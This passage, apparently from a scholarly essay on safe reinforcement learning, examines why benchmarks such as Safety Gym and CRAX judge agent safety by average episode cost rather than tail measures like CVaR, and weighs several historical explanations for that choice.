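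Safety-Gymnasium and Safe RLHF share at least four authors, so some of the people who maintained the robot benchmarks also introduced the same kind of limit into language model training.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark on which agents train up to 200 times faster than on comparable older ones, because the simulation runs on graphics processors. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty and includes seven safe learning algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues say the software could handle other kinds of constraint, but that they limit expected cost in their experiments "due to its popularity", which is the clearest reason given for that choice in any of these papers.

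CRAX also shows that the same cost budget can mean different things in different benchmarks. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average episode cost is below 25, the same budget that Ray and colleagues used. In Safety Gym's experiments each unsafe step cost 1, so 25 meant 25 unsafe steps out of 1,000. In some CRAX tasks, the cost instead increases the higher a robot rises above a permitted height, or the further it goes into a hazard, so a budget of 25 doesn't correspond to a set number of unsafe steps.

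One of the seven algorithms is a version of Sauté RL, which tries to keep every episode within budget. In the main comparison, Tomilin and colleagues judge it by its average cost, like the others. An algorithm that earns less reward because it meets a stricter constraint therefore gets no credit for meeting it.

Their formal definition is stricter than their test. It requires expected cost to be within the limit from *every* starting state, so an easy starting layout could not make up for a dangerous one. The test takes a single average over 128 episodes. That would be enough for a rough estimate of the tail, since the worst tenth would contain about 13 episodes per training run, or about 130 across the ten runs for each algorithm.

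Other measures have been available since at least 2021. Yang and colleagues reported Safety Gym's three averages for WCSAC during training. After training, they added CVaR at three levels, the share of episodes over budget, and a plot of the spread of costs. WCSAC at α = 0.9 went over budget about as often as SAC with an average limit but had far fewer extreme episodes. The three averages would not have revealed this difference. Thiago Simão co-wrote both the WCSAC paper and CRAX, so ignorance of the alternatives can't explain CRAX's choice of measure.

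### Four explanations

Safety research settled on averages in large part because limits on expected cost can reuse the mathematics developed for reward, which is the explanation Wachi and colleagues give. For CPO, for example, Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the difference in return between two policies, and the matching bound for cost followed immediately because they define expected cost in the same way as expected return. A limit on CVaR would have needed a new proof. Gu and colleagues add that two alternatives, optimising a percentile and optimising the mean minus the variance, are NP-hard in general.

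This explains why researchers train with average limits, but not why they test with averages. Training an agent to limit CVaR requires special methods, but calculating its CVaR from the test episodes is easy.

Inheritance from earlier work explains the tests better. A new algorithm has to compete with published results, and those results are mostly averages on tasks descended from Safety Gym. Tomilin and colleagues' remark about popularity and the continued use of the budget of 25 are direct evidence of this, and the contents of the shared libraries also support it. But inheritance can't explain how the practice started. Two of the methods in Wachi and colleagues' table that limit expected total cost came out in 2019, before Safety Gym, and researchers must have begun some of the 2020 papers before its release too.

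A third explanation is that people like to specify safety as an acceptable rate. OpenAI used an acceptable collision rate in its self-driving example and suggested that governments might one day use such measurements in safety standards. This is a documented reason for preferring constraints to fixed penalties, but a weaker reason for preferring averages, because the probability of failure is also a rate. If a car has at most one collision per trip, its average number of collisions per trip equals its probability of a collision.

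The last explanation, that researchers had no alternatives, is the least convincing. García and Fernández had reviewed several in 2015. The CPO paper cites Chow and colleagues' work on CVaR and chance constraints as an example of the rival primal-dual approach. Aviv Tamar, one of CPO's four authors, had published a method for optimising CVaR two years before the CPO paper.

The CPO paper gives a different reason for its choice of problem. It states that no existing method for continuous problems could guarantee that every policy during learning would satisfy the constraints. The goal was to make safety stricter by applying the constraints throughout training, not only to the finished agent. The paper doesn't say whether a stricter constraint on the tail of the cost distribution was also considered and rejected.

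A narrower and more plausible claim is that alternatives had been described but few were ready to use. Wachi and colleagues' table lists no shared library with a method for chance constraints or for limits on individual steps. A student who wanted to compare a new algorithm with several others could download more than a dozen that limit the average, but might have had to implement other kinds from scratch.

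### What "worst case" and "guarantee" mean

Researchers' vocabulary offers some evidence about what they took for granted. The phrase "worst case" has had at least four meanings in this literature:

| Work | What "worst case" refers to |
|---|---|
| Heger | The lowest return that could occur in any episode |
| Robust decision processes | Expected return or cost under the worst model in a set |
| Achiam and colleagues | The highest *expected* cost that one update could lead to |
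| Yang and colleagues | The average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes |

Only Heger's version of the worst case covers every episode. Yang and colleagues use the term "worst case" even at α = 0.9, where it covers nine episodes out of ten.

Each paper defines its terms, and Achiam and colleagues say in their introduction that the constraints are on expectations, so none of this is deceptive. But an engineer who read only the titles and abstracts could easily expect much more protection than the methods provide.

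The word "guarantee" has a similar problem. The CPO paper's abstract promises guarantees about the agent's behaviour throughout training, but these are approximate and concern expected cost. Wachi and colleagues list CPO as having no safety guarantee during or after training. They say the same of 10 of the other 16 online methods in their table that limit expected total cost.

Methods with stricter limits usually have stronger proofs. All four that limit the probability of failure come with a guarantee during training, as do nine of the ten that limit every step with probability one. But these proofs often depend on knowledge that deep reinforcement learning is meant to do without. Wachi and colleagues mention one chance-constrained method that assumes a known linear model of how the system moves, and note that most work on chance constraints relies on approximations or assumptions. Researchers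 who used "guarantee" more loosely were often working on problems where nobody could prove much.

### The argument about badly specified costs

Any debate among safety researchers about constraints around 2019 seems to have been about where the costs come from. People working on alignment, the problem of making an AI system behave as its users intend, objected that constraints only move mistakes from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues name no particular critic, but they describe a large body of work that tries to avoid hand-written safety rules altogether, including learning from human preferences and penalising agents for unnecessary side effects.

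They replied that constraints are compatible with this work and conjectured that dividing instructions into "do"s and "don't"s would make safety rules easier to learn.

Two years later Achiam was more critical of the alignment researchers. Achiam wrote in the thesis that some had concluded that the established methods of specification were unlikely to apply, and could be ignored, because it is hard to specify what an AI system should do. Achiam called this throwing out the baby with the bathwater, and conceded that few people held the view outright but thought that weaker forms of it were common.

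In Ray and colleagues' account of this exchange, the dispute is about whether the cost function measures the right thing, and nobody raises the choice between averaging that cost and limiting its tail. This may be because alignment researchers considered specification the more basic problem, and reasonably so, since a limit on CVaR is useless if the cost function ignores the harm in question. But even a perfect cost function doesn't settle the choice between policies A and B, and the critics apparently didn't press the defenders of constraints to justify using an average.

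### Habit, first step or division of labour

Researchers may have carried the habits of ordinary reinforcement learning into safety. The field had long compared agents by their average score on a shared set of games or simulated robots. Ray and colleagues name several such benchmarks as models for Safety Gym, and OpenAI predicted in its announcement that people would measure safety the same way they measure accuracy or performance. Average scores are reasonable for a video game, where a good round can make up for a bad one, but they are much harder to defend as a measure of safety.

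This reading is plausible but remains an inference, because none of these authors says they chose an average because scores in games are averages. The best evidence for it is that researchers often leave out tail measures they could calculate from episodes they have already run.

The choice of average limits can be read more charitably as a reasonable first step. OpenAI's announcement says that progress begins with measuring something, and the algorithms available in 2019 could not get Doggo to do useful work while satisfying even an average limit. Testing them against a stricter limit might have shown only that they all failed. Achiam's thesis says that Safety Gym can show whether a learning method is well designed, but not whether a system is safe to deploy, because its hazards are only crude versions of real ones. An average limit is good enough for testing whether an algorithm can meet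 a set target.

This reading is doubtful because nobody seems to have planned the second step. Ray and colleagues' suggestions for future work include better performance on Safety Gym, transfer between tasks, and costs learned from people, but not stricter statistics. Seven years later, Tomilin and colleagues still used an average limit of 25. Average limits are admittedly still difficult to meet on some tasks. Tomilin and colleagues found that no algorithm was best everywhere, and that learning safe behaviour from camera images was still largely unsolved. But researchers can report the tail of an algorithm's cost distribution even when it misses its average limit, and doing so would not make the task harder.

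The third reading is that different communities divided the work between them. Control engineers enforce strict constraints on systems they can model, while reinforcement learning researchers work on complicated systems they can't model. The benchmarks fit this reading. The tasks in safe-control-gym involve balancing a pole on a cart and flying a drone in one or two dimensions, and the software gives the controller the equations of motion. Doggo has twelve joint controls, the obstacles change position in every episode, and the agent gets no equations.

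But a division of labour only works if each side uses what the other produces. Yuan and colleagues describe "terminology gaps and disconnects" between the two communities, and built their software partly because researchers lacked shared tools for comparing their methods. Achiam's thesis describes a similar gap between AI safety research and engineering in general. Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers have common procedures for identifying hazards, setting requirements and checking that a system meets them. In Achiam's experience, most AI safety researchers had hardly heard of these procedures and risked wasting effort reinventing them.

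Achiam presents the advocacy of constraints as a partial attempt to close that gap. This brought over the idea of an explicit safety requirement, but the benchmark reduced risk to an average. The thesis defines risk in those fields as a measure that combines the severity and frequency of incidents. An average is only one way to combine them. It multiplies severity by frequency, so one accident with a cost of 1,000 counts the same as a thousand accidents with a cost of 1.

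The three readings explain different parts of the evidence. The first-step reading is fairly convincing for the early algorithms, because average limits were easier to analyse and already hard to meet. The division of labour explains why control engineers kept their stricter constraints, though the two sides exchanged too little for it to have been much of an arrangement. Habit best explains how researchers still report their results. It is also the easiest of the three to change, because researchers can add the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes to a results table without a new algorithm.
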